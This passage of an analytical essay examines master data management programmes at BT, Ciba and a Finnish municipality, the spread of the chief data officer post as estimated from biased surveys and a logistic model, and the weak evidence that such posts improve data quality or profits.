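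Changing how the rest of the company worked took much longer. BT created a steering group in 1998 and a company-wide information policy in 1999, but the policy alone did not win enough support from business managers, who had been told to do more with less. In 2000 the team began to reject any project that could not show a reasonable return, and managers responded better to financial returns than to a directive. By 2003 the programme was running more than fifty projects.

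Over seven years BT counted £700 million in benefits. More than £600 million of that came from its wholesale business, through savings such as not buying equipment it already had. But in 2003, six years after the first study, about 15% of network assets were still missing from the inventory. Each project defined its own measure of benefits, and Otto's sources at BT were mainly the people who ran the work. Some of the core team had since moved to selling data quality services to BT's customers. It is believable that BT benefited, but the £700 million figure is an internal estimate.

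Ciba, by contrast, had a launch date for its new system. From mid-2005 to August 2008 it replaced its local systems with a single global one from the software company SAP, using a project team of around 200, half of them outside consultants. The master data work cost 1% of the budget. Ciba first limited that work to moving records to the new system, then realised that nobody had decided who would own the data or how staff would maintain them afterwards. A second team started on those questions half a year late, when the design of the new system was nearly finished, and part of the design had to change.

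The teams did not have time to clean the old data or ask departments what they needed, so they moved good and bad records alike into the new system. In early 2008 consultants from SAP, which had sold Ciba the software, gave Ciba's master data management top marks in all eight categories, but at the end of that year the system still held many duplicate customer and supplier records. By then, twelve years after building its first central database, Ciba had owners, eight data stewards and documented procedures. Weber and Ofner could describe the benefits but not quantify them, and wrote that data quality still had to improve significantly.

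The Finnish municipality set its goals in 2008 and ran two projects from November 2010 to June 2013. It chose a design, a hybrid of the registry and the central hub, only at the end of that period. Managers had hesitated to buy another system because they already had about 400 and were worried about the cost. One of the three original goals lapsed because the municipality decided not to build new software in the style that the goal depended on.

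Vilminko-Heikkinen managed the second of these projects, and so had a close view of it and a stake in its outcome. *Data, Technology, and People* (2017), a dissertation on the same work, reports that master data management became part of the organisation's routine during those 32 months. This is evidence of a change in practice, but it doesn't show whether the records improved.

The three cases are not a representative sample, and companies that let researchers in are probably prouder of their programmes than most. Still, long runs of projects are not unusual. One of the ten company cases in *Corporate Data Quality* (Otto and Österle, 2016) covers product data projects at Festo, a maker of automation equipment, between 1990 and 2009.

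### Where the time went

Software has greatly reduced the work of comparing records. *Record Linkage*, a set of seminar slides from Eustat, the Basque statistics office, reports that one kind of matching took 3,000 clerks six months by hand, and 5% of the matches were false. In 1988 computers made 70% of the matches, and 600 clerks finished in a month and a half. In 1990 computers made 75%, 200 clerks finished in the same time, and only 0.2% of the matches were false. The work fell from 18,000 clerk-months to 300, though the jobs may have differed in size.

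Software is also well suited to standardising addresses and, once somebody has built the connections, to sending back the agreed record. Ciba had not built these connections by 2008, so its staff copied approved records into the main system by hand.

The mathematics of matching was almost forty years old when Ciba moved its duplicates into the new system, but Ciba was short of time to use it and of people who could say which records should match. The furniture firm would have the same difficulty, because its departments might define "customer" differently. Sales might count anyone who has asked for a quote, billing the person who pays, and delivery whoever lives at the address. The software should merge the mother and daughter in the example if a customer is a household, but not if a customer is a person. The firm cannot estimate m and u, or tell a steward what to do with the pair, until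 the three departments agree on a definition.

Faster software does not shorten the wait for such agreement, which depends on meetings between people who have other jobs. Ciba's data owners met once a month, so a dispute that missed one meeting could wait weeks for the next. Some of the municipality's definitions came from government agencies, and a change by one of them could alter the local data model.

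Funding can secure some of the attention needed, but most firms seem not to provide it. *Master data management statistics*, a page by the software vendor Veridion, reports that 16% of programmes are funded as organisation-wide initiatives, a figure it credits to the consultancy McKinsey. Veridion adds that most firms treat the work as a matter for IT, which has no authority to decide what counts as a customer.

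The research and advisory firm Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2027 generative AI would let companies see value from these programmes 40% sooner. Its examples include cataloguing and classifying data. These tasks are closer to the listing and standardising that software already helped with than to getting three departments to agree.

### How often do programmes fail?

A widely repeated figure is that 75% of master data programmes fail. Dataversity's *Common Master Data Management (MDM) Pitfalls* and Semarchy's *Mastering MDM how to get it right the first time* both credit it to Gartner. The Dataversity piece adds that the rate has risen by 9% since 2015, but doesn't make clear whether that means nine percentage points. Semarchy sells master data software, so a high failure rate helps it sell advice on avoiding failure.

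No published study with a sample and a definition of failure appears to support the 75% figure. Gartner's 2024 release gives 80%, but that is a forecast of how many data governance initiatives will fail by 2027. Profisee's *Making an Effective Business Case for Master Data Management*, from another vendor, says that 85% of programmes never get past the pilot or implementation stage. That does not support the 75% either, because programmes that stall before launch are a different group from those that launch but disappoint.

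Profisee's explanation is more useful than its percentage. Profisee mainly blames a missing or mistaken business case, and it counts "better data quality" among the weak ones. BT's experience fits this, since its managers cooperated more once each project had a figure in pounds. Ciba is a partial counterexample, because its top management was already convinced and the master data team never had to calculate a business case. The team had money and the board's support but lacked the time to clean the data.

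Ciba's programme also shows why any single failure rate would be hard to interpret. The programme launched, cost little and won top marks from SAP's consultants, so it succeeded by Profisee's standard. But a manager at Ciba whose goal was one record for each customer could reasonably have called it a failure.

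## How long did chief data officers take to spread, and why did firms appoint them?

At Ciba, data owners who could not settle a dispute had to take it to the board, because no executive was in charge of the company's data. A chief data officer fills that gap. Firms first created the post in the early 2000s, and by 2026 nine in ten firms in the best-known survey of large companies had one. That share is almost certainly too high for large companies in general. The speed is easier to estimate. It took more than ten years for 10% of large North American firms to have a chief data officer, and going from 10% to 90% seems to take another 15 to 20 years.

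### The first appointments

Most accounts put the first chief data officer at Capital One, a US bank and credit card company. *Banking on Chief Data Officers* (Ann All, 2015) names Cathy Doss and dates her appointment to 2002, while Lee and colleagues date the post to 2003. Both accounts appeared more than ten years after the event. At least one list has Visa appointing one earlier, in 2001. Joseph Bugajski was Visa's chief data officer, according to the biography printed with his conference talk, *Master Data Management (MDM) Improves Information Quality to Deliver Value* (2009), but the biography gives no dates.

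Yahoo named Usama Fayyad its first chief data officer in a press release of 13 December 2004, and KDnuggets reprinted part of it in *Yahoo! Appoints Dr. Usama Fayyad as Chief Data Officer* (2004). He was to run the company's data strategy, policies and systems, and he reported to the chief technology officer. A year later Fayyad told Piatetsky-Shapiro (2005), in *Usama Fayyad Interview 5*, that Yahoo was the first company to hire a chief data officer. If the Capital One and Visa accounts are right, he was mistaken, though the mistake would be an easy one because firms have little reason to announce internal posts.

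A year or two either way hardly affects an estimate of how fast the post spread, but the definition of a chief data officer matters more. Lee and colleagues include executives who do the job under another title, whom a count of titles would miss. They also mention the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, which created 11 chief data officers, one in each bureau, so a count of officers instead of organisations would include the Commission 11 times.

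### The annual survey

The most quoted figures come from a yearly survey of executives at large firms, which the consultancy NewVantage Partners began in 2012, when 12% of the firms had a chief data officer. The share was 67.9% in the *Big Data and AI Executive Survey 2019* (2019). It reached 84.3% in the 2025 edition, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Chief Data Officer Role*, and 90% in the 2026 edition, according to The National Law Review's *The State of AI* (2026). Recent editions also count chief data and analytics officers.

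Nearly 110 firms took part in 2026, including global brands and members of the Fortune 1000, the thousand largest US companies by revenue. NewVantage never claimed that they were a representative sample. ESJ's *Enterprise Execs Say Big Data Has Hit Mainstream* (2016) reports that the consultancy called its 2016 survey "anecdotal" rather than "scientific" and meant it to capture the views of executives who came to its roundtable breakfasts. Those executives probably worked for firms that already took data seriously.

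The survey's participants also changed over the years. These figures come from NewVantage Partners' *Big Data Executive Survey 2017*, the 2019 edition, and two later editions, *Data and AI Leadership Executive Survey 2022* and *Data and Analytics Leadership Annual Executive Survey 2023*. The later two are under the name of Wavestone, the French consultancy that bought NewVantage.

| Edition | Firms with a chief data officer | Firms taking part | Respondents who lead data or analytics | Respondents from financial services |
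| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 55.9% | 50 | 54.9% | 75.8% |
| 2019 | 67.9% | nearly 65 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| 2021 | 65.0% | 85 | 76.0% | 66.3% |
| 2022 | 73.7% | 94 | 77.0% | 60.0% |
| 2023 | 82.6% | 116 | 84.6% | 57.3% |

The share of firms with a chief data officer rose along with the share of survey respondents who lead data or analytics. (The 2017 figure for respondents would be 66% if it included heads of big data, a title that later editions dropped.) Some of this is to be expected, because as more firms create the post, more people hold it and can answer surveys. But firms without a chief data officer are probably under-represented, because they have no obvious person to invite and whoever is invited has less reason to reply. Wavestone treats the record number of data leaders among its respondents as a sign that the role is spreading, but the number would also rise if the consultancy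 invited more of them.

The total rose even though the change in respondents' industries should have lowered it. Banks and insurers appointed chief data officers early, and their share of respondents shrank. Either the post was spreading quickly in other industries, or firms in those industries tended to join the survey after appointing someone.

Small year-to-year changes in the share mean very little. It fell between 2019 and 2021, but even a random sample of 85 firms could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction.

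Having a chief data officer does not mean that this person is in charge of the data. In 2019, 67.9% of firms had one, but only 48.1% of executives said that the chief data or analytics officer had primary responsibility for data, and 28.4% said that their firm had no single point of accountability. In 2022 these figures were 73.7%, 52.0% and 21.8%. In both years, about a fifth of the firms seem to have had a chief data officer who did not have primary responsibility for data.

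### Counts from outside the survey

PwC's *The steady rise of the Chief Data Officer* looked for chief data officers at the world's 2,500 largest listed companies. It counted a company only if one person, in top management or one level below, was in charge of its strategic approach to data. It found 530 such companies, or 21%. Its figures for banks and insurers date from 2021. In the survey published in January 2022, 73.7% of firms had a chief data officer.

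PwC's companies were more international than the survey's, which explains part of the gap. The share with a chief data officer was 34% in North America, 26% in Europe and 7% in the Asia-Pacific region, which supplied the most companies of the three. Among banks and insurers it was more than 40%. None of these figures is close to 73.7%. PwC also defined the role strictly, and notes that some companies had divided the job between other executives, such as the chief information officer. The share of large North American firms with somebody doing the job was probably above 34% but well below the survey's figure.

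We can estimate how over-represented firms with a chief data officer were. If 34 of 100 firms have one, and half of those answer the survey but only a tenth of the other 66 do, the consultancy hears from 17 firms with a chief data officer and about 7 without, and reports a share of about 72%. The odds that a responding firm has the post are then 17 to 6.6, five times the actual odds of 34 to 66, because firms with the post were five times as likely to answer.

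The same comparison is possible for two earlier dates. In January 2014, Gartner's *By 2015, 25 Percent of Large Global Organizations Will Have Appointed Chief Data Officers* (2014) put the number of chief data officers in large organisations at just over 100, more than double the number in 2012, with 65% of them in the United States. That suggests about 50 worldwide in 2012, 33 of them in the United States. Even if all 33 worked for Fortune 1000 companies, only about 3% of those companies would have had one, whereas the survey's 12% would mean 120. For 2015, the consultancy Capgemini, quoted in All, put the share of financial services companies with a chief data officer at nearly 16%.

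| Period | Outside count | Survey | Survey's odds compared with the outside count's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | About 3% of large US companies (from Gartner's figures) | 12.0% | 4 times as high |
| 2015–16 | Nearly 16% of financial firms (Capgemini) | 54.0% | 6 times as high |
| 2021–22 | 34% of large listed firms in North America (PwC) | 73.7% | 5 times as high |

The three outside counts cover different groups of firms, so the last column reflects both uneven response rates and real differences between the groups. Gartner must also have missed some appointments. Still, the survey's figures were too high by a similar factor each time, so they are a better guide to how fast the post spread than to how many firms had it.

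### Fifteen years, with conditions

New practices often spread along an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first because there are few examples to copy, faster in the middle, and slow again when few firms are left to adopt. The usual formula is the logistic, in which the share p of firms with the practice grows each year by roughly k × p × (1 − p). Here 1 − p is the share of firms yet to adopt, and k measures how quickly adopters influence them.

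The curve becomes a straight line if one plots ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds, in place of p. This quantity rises by k every year. It is −2.20 when p is 10% and +2.20 when p is 90%, so the distance between them is 4.39. The adoption time T, meaning the years a practice takes to go from 10% to 90% of a stated group, is therefore:

T = 4.39/k

For the survey's first seven years, the calculation goes as follows:

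- In 2012, p was 12%, and ln(0.12/0.88) = −1.99.
- In 2019, p was 67.9%, and ln(0.679/0.321) = 0.75.
- The rise of 2.74 over seven years gives k = 0.39, so T is about 11 years.

If the end point is 90% in 2026, the log-odds rise by 4.19 over fourteen years, which gives k = 0.30 and an adoption time of about 15 years.

The answers differ because the spread slowed down, with k falling from 0.39 between 2012 and 2019 to 0.21 between 2019 and 2026. A logistic curve has a constant k, so the formula is only a rough summary here. It also puts the halfway point of the fourteen-year curve in late 2018, although the survey had passed 50% by 2016. The fastest rise, from 12% to 54%, came between 2012 and 2016, and some of it may be due to a change in who answered. NewVantage originally aimed the survey at business and technology decision-makers in general, but by 2017 more than half of the respondents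 led data or analytics.

The formula also assumes that every firm in the group will eventually adopt the post. That may be wrong, since 17.5% of executives in the 2019 survey thought the chief data officer was an interim or unnecessary role. If 5% of firms never appoint one, the post would take about 13 years to spread from 10% to 90% of the firms that will ever have it.

A survey can overstate the share of firms with a chief data officer and still give the right adoption time. If firms with a chief data officer are always five times as likely to answer, the odds are five times too high every year. This adds ln 5 = 1.61 to every point on the line, which moves the line up but leaves its slope, k, unchanged. The dates would still be wrong. With k = 0.30, the survey would show each level of adoption more than five years too early.

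This only works if the over-representation is constant, and it may not be, because the mix of respondents changed. The outside counts provide a check independent of the survey. They rise from 3.3% of large US firms in 2012 to 34% of large North American ones in 2021, which gives k = 0.30 and an adoption time of about 15 years, the same as the survey. If Gartner had missed half of the chief data officers in 2012, the adoption time would be about 20 years. With or without that correction, large North American firms would reach 90% in the early 2030s, roughly thirty years after Capital One's appointment.

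Forecasters expected the post to spread faster than it did. In January 2014 Gartner predicted that 25% of large global organisations would have a chief data officer by 2015. By July 2015, All reports, it predicted that 25% of organisations would have one by 2017. In 2021 only 21% of PwC's 2,500 companies, a different group, had one.

PwC thought that half of the companies it studied could have a chief data officer within three years, which would imply an adoption time of about 10 years. It based this on the growth rate at the time, having found that almost half of the officers had taken up their posts since 2019. But many of those recent arrivals were probably replacing someone rather than filling a new post, since MIT Sloan Management Review reports that 53.7% of chief data officers serve less than three years.

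### Who appointed them first

Gartner found that banking, government and insurance were the first three industries to appoint chief data officers, in that order. The first significant appointments in advertising came in 2013. In Capgemini's 2015 figures, financial services ranked ahead of health care (11%) and the public sector (9%). In 2021, banks employed 23% of the chief data officers PwC found, while utilities, property companies and carmakers were far behind.

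The differences between countries are just as large. In 2014 Gartner found that 65% of chief data officers were in the United States and 20% in the United Kingdom, with the rest in about ten other countries. PwC found 272 in the United States, 37 in France, 12 in Australia, and four each in Sweden and Spain. Because PwC looked only at the largest listed companies, countries with few of them will have low numbers. Australia's 12, for example, came from only 49 companies, a share of 24%, which is more than three times the share for the whole Asia-Pacific region. PwC also found that companies with higher revenues and more employees were more likely to have the post, wherever they were based.

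### Reporting rules and the wish to look modern

In *Make room in the executive suite*, NewVantage founder Randy Bean told Brown that the post emerged after the 2008 financial crisis to meet standards for data quality, transparency and compliance. This fits the early lead of banks and insurers, but it can't explain the appointments at Capital One, Yahoo and Visa, which came before the crisis.

*Managing Big Data*, a sociology paper on chief data officers in American finance between 2006 and 2019, gives two causes for their appointment. One is regulation after the financial crisis, particularly the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required financial firms to report more data. The other is competition from platform businesses, online companies that connect large numbers of users. When these moved into financial services in the 2010s, established firms appointed chief data officers as part of a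 wider effort to appear more "data-driven".

It may not be obvious why a rule about reports should lead to a new executive. Suppose a regulator asks a bank how much it would lose if a certain company went bankrupt. The bank's lending, bond and derivatives departments each have the company in their records, perhaps under three different names. This is the furniture firm's address problem again, except that a regulator is waiting for the answer. Somebody has to get the departments to agree on which records refer to the same company, and then answer for the total. (Regulators later gave the largest banks rules and a deadline for this kind of work, with mixed results.)

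The wish to look data-driven differs from the other motives because announcing the appointment partly satisfies it. PwC compared the annual reports of 1,000 companies and found that those with a chief data officer mentioned data 30% more often than those without. Chief data officers may get their companies to talk about data, or it could equally be that companies eager to talk about data are the ones that appoint them. Either way, the finding doesn't show that the data got better.

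Sociologists had described both pressures long before firms had chief data officers. In 1983, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field often become alike for reasons other than efficiency. They described three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from the law and from others an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure leads organisations that are unsure what to do to copy those that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from hiring people with the same training, who meet at the same events and bring the same ideas about how an organisation should look.

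Dodd-Frank is a fairly clear case of coercion, although the Act required data and let firms decide who should produce them. The response to the platform businesses looks like imitation under uncertainty, since an established bank could not easily tell which part of its rivals' success came from how they managed data. *Managing Big Data* does not list professional networks as a cause, but many existed. Gartner promoted its 2014 forecast alongside its own conferences on the subject, and NewVantage's breakfasts brought the same executives together every year. PwC ended its account of the 530 by suggesting that firms without a chief data officer ask who is looking after their data. All three sold advice to the firms they were counting. Nobody seems to have measured how many appointments came about this way.

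In the same year, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker published a study of how American cities adopted civil service rules, such as hiring by examination, between 1880 and 1935. Where a state required the rules, its cities adopted them quickly. Elsewhere the rules spread gradually. Early on, a city's characteristics, such as its size and the make-up of its population, helped to predict whether it would adopt them. Later these characteristics predicted much less, because cities were adopting the rules to meet expectations of what a proper city should have.

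Chief data officers seem to have followed the first half of that pattern. Yahoo had an obvious use for one. Fayyad told Piatetsky-Shapiro that his group noticed that people often read their email and the news in the same session. When the email team tested a page with headlines on it, departures among the users most likely to leave fell by 40%. Lee and colleagues describe other practical reasons, such as a public embarrassment over a faulty report, or a merger that left a company with two sets of records. Another reason to appoint someone senior was that some data managers, like the one at the US healthcare institution, lacked the rank to overrule other executives.

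It is less clear whether firms later began appointing chief data officers because large firms are expected to have one. That may well have happened among the firms in the survey, 90% of which had one. But in PwC's count, a company's chances of having one still depended heavily on its industry and region in 2021. If the post had become standard at large companies by then, a carmaker should have been about as likely to have one as a bank.

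The purpose firms give for the post has changed, which fits a shift from appointing data chiefs because of rules to appointing them for appearances. In 2017, 56% of executives in the survey described the role as mainly defensive, meaning it existed to satisfy regulators. By 2022 only 35.7% did, and in 2026, according to The National Law Review, 85.5% said the focus was on growth and innovation. But by then most respondents were data leaders describing their own jobs. Bean told Brown that just about everyone in the role wants to work on growth, but that money for compliance is easier to get.

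If Tolbert and Zucker's cities are a guide, how fast a post spreads depends partly on why firms create it. A rule reaches every bank it covers at about the same time, but a firm that copies others has to wait until another firm has created the post. A firm can create a single post quickly, so for most of the 15 to 20 years, firms without one probably had not yet seen a reason to create it.

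## Did data get better once someone was in charge?

Nobody has shown that appointing a chief data officer generally makes a firm's data better. Researchers have mostly studied profits, which are easy to look up, and one comparison found that firms with a chief data officer became more profitable. That probably has as much to do with which firms appoint one as with what the officer does. The few studies that checked data directly found many errors, but nobody seems to have repeated them in a way that would show whether the data improved over time.

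### Profits before and after an appointment

If a chief data officer gets the furniture firm's departments to agree on each customer's address, the firm should save on second deliveries, and some of the saving should eventually reach its profits. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of Appointing a Chief Data Officer (CDO) on Firm Performance*, looked for this kind of effect in 86 listed companies. One of them, Richard Wang, had argued for stronger data posts since 1991. They searched LinkedIn for people with the exact title and kept companies that had appointed one by the end of 2013. They then compared the two years before the appointment with the two years after on return on assets (profit as a percentage of the value of what the company owns), sales growth, and the ratio of the company's market value to its value in the accounts. None of the three changed significantly.

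That doesn't rule out a useful effect. Return on assets rose by 0.4 percentage points on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 3.2. The researchers could not have distinguished a two-point gain from chance, though a gain of that size would matter a great deal to a large company. They also suggested that two years may be too short for better data to show up in the accounts. Without a comparison group, they could not separate the effect of the appointment from that of a recession or a boom.

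They did report that companies performed better the longer their chief data officer had been in the job, up to a point. But they measured performance in the two years after the appointment and counted the officer's whole tenure. For anyone who stayed longer than two years, part of the tenure came after the performance it was supposed to explain. Companies that were doing well may have been more likely to keep their executives.

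A year later Nie, Talburt and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of chief data officer presence on firm performance*, added a comparison group. They took 64 companies with a chief data officer and 64 without, and collected the accounts of all of them from the same financial database. To compare the two groups they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works on the differences within pairs:

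1. Take the difference in, say, return on sales between the two companies in each pair.
2. Rank the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring which company did better.
3. Add up the ranks of the pairs in which the company with a data chief did better, and separately the ranks of the other pairs.

The ranks from 1 to 64 add up to 2,080, so if the post makes no difference, each total should be about 1,040. A lopsided split is unlikely to arise by chance. Because the test uses ranks, one company with an enormous profit cannot decide the result by itself.

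Profit ratios rose significantly after companies appointed a chief data officer, and were significantly higher than in the companies without one. Two cost ratios were lower and one was higher. Larger companies gained more in return on sales but not on the other measures. In the dissertation *Impact of the Chief Data Officer on Firm Performance*, Nie (2019) found that the officer's work experience and education were also related to performance, so some of the benefit may depend on whom the company hires.

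Pairing makes companies alike only in the features used to match them. A company that creates the post may also be buying new systems, hiring analysts or starting afresh under a new chief executive, and any of these could raise profits. Results can also depend on how long after the appointment they are measured. *CDO Positions* (Ojimadu, 2022), a master's paper at York University in Canada, applied the method to 18 pairs of companies on the Toronto Stock Exchange, matched by industry and size. In the first year of the appointment, the companies with a data chief had a return on assets of 0.2%, against 2.8% for their partners. After that, the gap was no longer significant.

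Ojimadu concludes that struggling companies appoint data chiefs, who then help them recover quickly. But companies tend to do better after an unusually bad year, whoever they hire. Also, with only 18 pairs, only a large gap counts as significant, so the gap may have shrunk less than the test suggests. When Ojimadu adjusted for the calendar year and each company's performance the year before, having a data chief made no significant difference to any of the eight profit and cost ratios.

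Strong companies may also be more likely to create the post. In *Value-creating chief data officers*, published in strategy+business, PwC followed up its count of the 2,500 largest listed companies and found that those with a data chief had grown faster in revenue and profit in every year since 2017. Its researchers thought this might be because high-performing companies often hold a lot of data and so need someone to manage it. If some companies appoint a data chief because they are in trouble and others because they are thriving, it is hard to know whether a simple comparison overstates or understates the effect of having one.

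In *The Chief Digital Officer Position and Its Firm-Level Impact*, Hiller used a stronger design to study a different post, the executive who leads a company's shift to digital business. One of his methods compares companies that were about equally likely to create the post, as estimated from their characteristics. Another compares each company with itself over time, which removes the influence of company traits that stay the same. He found no evidence that the post improved performance. Chief data officers do a different job, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but the advantage of the 64 matched companies might well shrink if it were tested with the same methods.

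Investors don't seem to expect much either. *Stock Market Reaction to Chief Data or Digital Officers Appointments* (Nishant, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) found that share prices generally did not react to new chief data officer or chief digital officer posts. The reaction was more positive when the company had strong growth prospects and no chief information officer, whose job can overlap with the new one.

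### The last hundred records

Counting errors is a better way to tell whether data improved than looking at profits, which depend on many other things. Thomas Redman, who had used control charts on AT&T's telephone bills, worked with Tadhg Nagle and David Sammon of Cork University Business School on a check that any manager can do. They published the first results in 2017. According to *Only 3% of companies have data that passes quality standards tests* in Becker's Hospital Review, a manager lists the 10 to 15 most important fields in the department's records and pulls up the last 100 pieces of work. The team marks the obvious errors, and the score is the number of records without any. At the furniture firm, an order with a missing flat number would fail even if every other field was right.

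*Assessing data quality* (Nagle, Redman and Sammon, 2020) analysed 75 of these checks, collected over two years. On average, 47% of recent records had at least one critical error. The managers had agreed beforehand that a score below the high 90s would not be good enough, but only 3% of the scores, about two of the 75, reached the acceptable level of 97. According to KMWorld's *Data quality goes mainstream*, half of the managers found that fewer than 60% of their records were correct, and in the lowest-scoring quarter only about 30% were.

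These scores sound worse than they are, because a single bad field fails a record. If a record has 12 fields and errors fall on them independently, the record's chance of being right is one field's chance raised to the 12th power.

| Fields with an error | Records with no error | Where this falls in the results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 400 | 97% | The lowest acceptable score |
| 1 in 100 | 89% | Better than most, but not acceptable |
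| 1 in 20 | 54% | Close to the average |
| 1 in 10 | 28% | Close to the worst quarter |

So the average department may have had about 95% of its fields right and still had errors in almost half its records. Errors tend to cluster, for example when one clerk is in a hurry, so the share of bad fields was probably somewhat higher than in the table. The 95% resembles the results of a 1991 survey by Hansen and Wang, in which more than half of the organisations put the accuracy of their records at 95% or less. But those were estimates by computing managers, and the resemblance is too loose to prove that nothing had improved in between.

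The participants were managers from companies and government agencies on executive training courses. They chose which records to check, and may have picked data they already doubted. But they marked only obvious errors, so they could have missed others, such as the old address of a customer who had moved.

To find out whether a chief data officer helps, the same departments would have to run the same data check before and after the appointment, ideally alongside departments in firms without one. No such study seems to exist. Bank supervisors have rated the same large banks more than once, but only on how well the banks handle risk data.

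### Ratings that depend on who answers

The evidence that covers several years is a survey of opinion, run by Drexel University's LeBow College of Business and Precisely, a company that sells data software. In their *2023 Data Integrity Trends and Insights Report* (2023), 66% of more than 450 data professionals rated their organisation's data quality as average or worse. A year later, in the *2025 Outlook* (2024), the figure was 77% of 565. Over the same period, the share of organisations with a data governance programme rose from 60% to 71%.

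It would be odd if governance made data worse. BigDATAwire's *Data Governance Programs Expand, But Trust in Data Declines, Precisely Finds* (2024) raised the possibility that quality had stayed about the same and firms had become more aware of its faults, and Precisely's chief technology officer agreed that this was more likely. At the furniture firm, the steward might find hundreds of mismatches that nobody had counted before in her first month of comparing the three sets of addresses, and managers would then rate their data lower although the records had not changed. A drop in ratings is therefore hard to interpret in the early years of a programme. The mix of respondents to Precisely's survey had also changed, with the share from computing firms falling from 28% to 16%.

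The reported fall in trust is even less reliable. In 2023 people rated their trust in the data on a five-point scale, and 55% chose "average" or lower. In 2024 they could say that they trusted the data completely, somewhat or not at all, and 67% did not choose "completely". Someone with "high" trust in 2023 could easily have chosen "somewhat" a year later.

In Drexel LeBow and Precisely's *2026 State of Data Integrity and AI Readiness* (2026), 67% of respondents had high trust in their data, up from 33% in the previous survey, and 87% thought their data was ready for AI, up from 12%. But the new survey covered only data and analytics leaders, mostly at larger companies. In the previous one, more than half of the answers came from people who were not managers, and 53% came from companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. Drexel LeBow and Precisely say this probably accounts for many of the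 differences. Larger companies may have better data, or the people in charge of data may think better of it than the people who work with it. Even among the leaders, 43% named data readiness as one of their biggest obstacles.

In this survey, 71% of leaders whose organisations had a governance programme had high trust in their data, against 50% of those without one. This comparison is more useful because it involves only leaders answering the same question, and it is the best sign in these surveys that governance helps. But a leader who runs a programme has reasons to believe that it works, and a well-managed company is likely to have both a programme and good data.

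### How settled is the post?

The same caution applies to surveys about the chief data officer's own standing. In 2024, 51.0% of respondents to the yearly survey that NewVantage began thought the role was very successful and well established, according to IT Brew's *Chief data officers say their role is still on a self-discovery journey*. The figure fell to 47.6% in the 2025 edition (Bean, 2025, *2025 AI and data leadership*), then rose to nearly 70% in the 2026 edition, according to Data Privacy + Cybersecurity Insider, a blog by the law firm Robinson+Cole.

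Bean's 2025 respondents came from 125 large organisations, and 90.6% of them were chief data officers or held similar posts in data or AI, so most were judging their own job. The 2026 figures come from nearly 110 firms. A 22-point rise would be too large to be chance if both samples were random, but firms take part by invitation, and a different set of firms could produce a different answer. The wording may also have changed, since the blog's account uses "successful" where accounts of the 2025 survey use "very successful".

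Some of the rise may still be real. Companies became much more interested in AI, and many gave their AI work to their data chiefs. Gartner (2025) surveyed 504 data leaders around the world in late 2024 and found that 36% reported to the chief executive. It warned that they would have to be seen as essential to AI to keep their place among the top executives.

Estimates of how long chief data officers last vary by source. Dataversity's *The Changing Role of the Chief Data Officer* gives an average tenure of about two and a half years but cites no source. That is close to Bean's figures, in which 24.1% of tenures were under two years and 53.7% were under three. Only about one in eight of the posts at the surveyed firms had been created since 2022, so most of the officers with short tenures had probably replaced someone.

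Deloitte (2026) disputes the idea that data executives change jobs often. In August and September 2025, it surveyed 100 senior data and AI executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Of these, 56% expected to retire in their position and only 9% planned to leave it or change careers soon. In Deloitte's *Blazing the AI trail* (2026), 28% expected to stay five years, and 34% up to ten years or longer.

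These are expectations, though, from people who still had the job. Deloitte's survey missed anyone who had already been pushed out, and few executives expect to be dismissed. Many of its respondents may well leave after three years even if they want to stay for ten. One recruiter told MIT Sloan Management Review that more data leaders had come looking for work in the past year than in all the recruiter's previous years in the field.

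Turnover matters for data quality because the work is slow. BT's inventory still had gaps six years after its first study, and the US hospital's data chief needed several roles to make her improvements last. An officer who leaves after two and a half years will usually hand over unfinished work, and the successor may want to start again.

### Appointments for show

A general argument made by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan in 1977 may explain why firms keep appointing chief data officers when the benefits are so uncertain. They argued that many formal structures exist because society regards them as the proper way to run an organisation. Having these structures brings approval, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not they help with the work. Following them to the letter might even get in the way, so organisations decouple the formal structure from daily work.

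Meyer and Rowan also explained how organisations keep their formal structures decoupled from their actual work. Such organisations avoid close inspection, leave goals vague and measure what is easy to achieve, as when a hospital reports how many patients it treated and not how many it cured. A firm that reports having a chief data officer, 40 stewards and a data council, but never checks even 100 of its records, would fit their description. Outsiders could not tell it from a firm that checks its records every month but prefers not to publish the errors. Either decoupling or ordinary discretion would produce the shortage of evidence on results.

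Surveys of practice suggest a gap between having the structure and using it. *2026 Global Data Management Benchmark Report Released by EDM* (Digital IT News, 2026) reports that the chief data officer's role is now mainstream, yet only about 31% of the organisations surveyed reported an advanced capability in data strategy. While 77% had set up an analytics capability, 19% had reached maturity in staff adoption and training.

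The best-known test of when organisations adopt a practice for its benefits and when for appearances comes from American hospitals. James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell (1997) studied more than 2,700 hospitals as they adopted total quality management, the manufacturing approach that Wang and his colleagues had adapted to data. Early adopters tended to tailor the methods to their own problems and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to copy what had become the standard version and gained legitimacy. Contact with other hospitals helped early adopters tailor their programmes but encouraged late ones to conform.

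The furniture firm would resemble an early adopter if it appointed a steward because its vans kept going to the wrong buildings, and a late one if it copied, even sincerely, a data council that a bank had set up to satisfy regulators. A late hospital may have carried out the whole standard programme, so the study is better evidence that a practice can be followed without achieving its goal than that it can exist only on paper. The early hospitals may also have been better managed to begin with, as may companies that choose to appoint a data chief.

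If chief data officers followed the hospitals' pattern, the first firms to appoint one should have gained the most. The 86 companies in the 2017 study were all early, since Gartner counted just over 100 chief data officers in large organisations around that time. They showed no significant gain. Given the wide margins of error, this doesn't refute the idea, but it doesn't support it.

A post that a firm creates for show can later become a real job. András Tilcsik (2010) described a government agency in a post-Communist country that adopted new budgeting rules on paper while its managers went on allocating money as before. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people who understood the rules. These recruits believed in them, and as their numbers grew, the agency began to follow the rules. Something similar could happen at a firm that appoints a chief data officer to impress investors. The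 officer needs a team, which might include a steward who starts calling customers about their addresses. The job of the US hospital's data chief grew in a similar way, though it began for more practical reasons.

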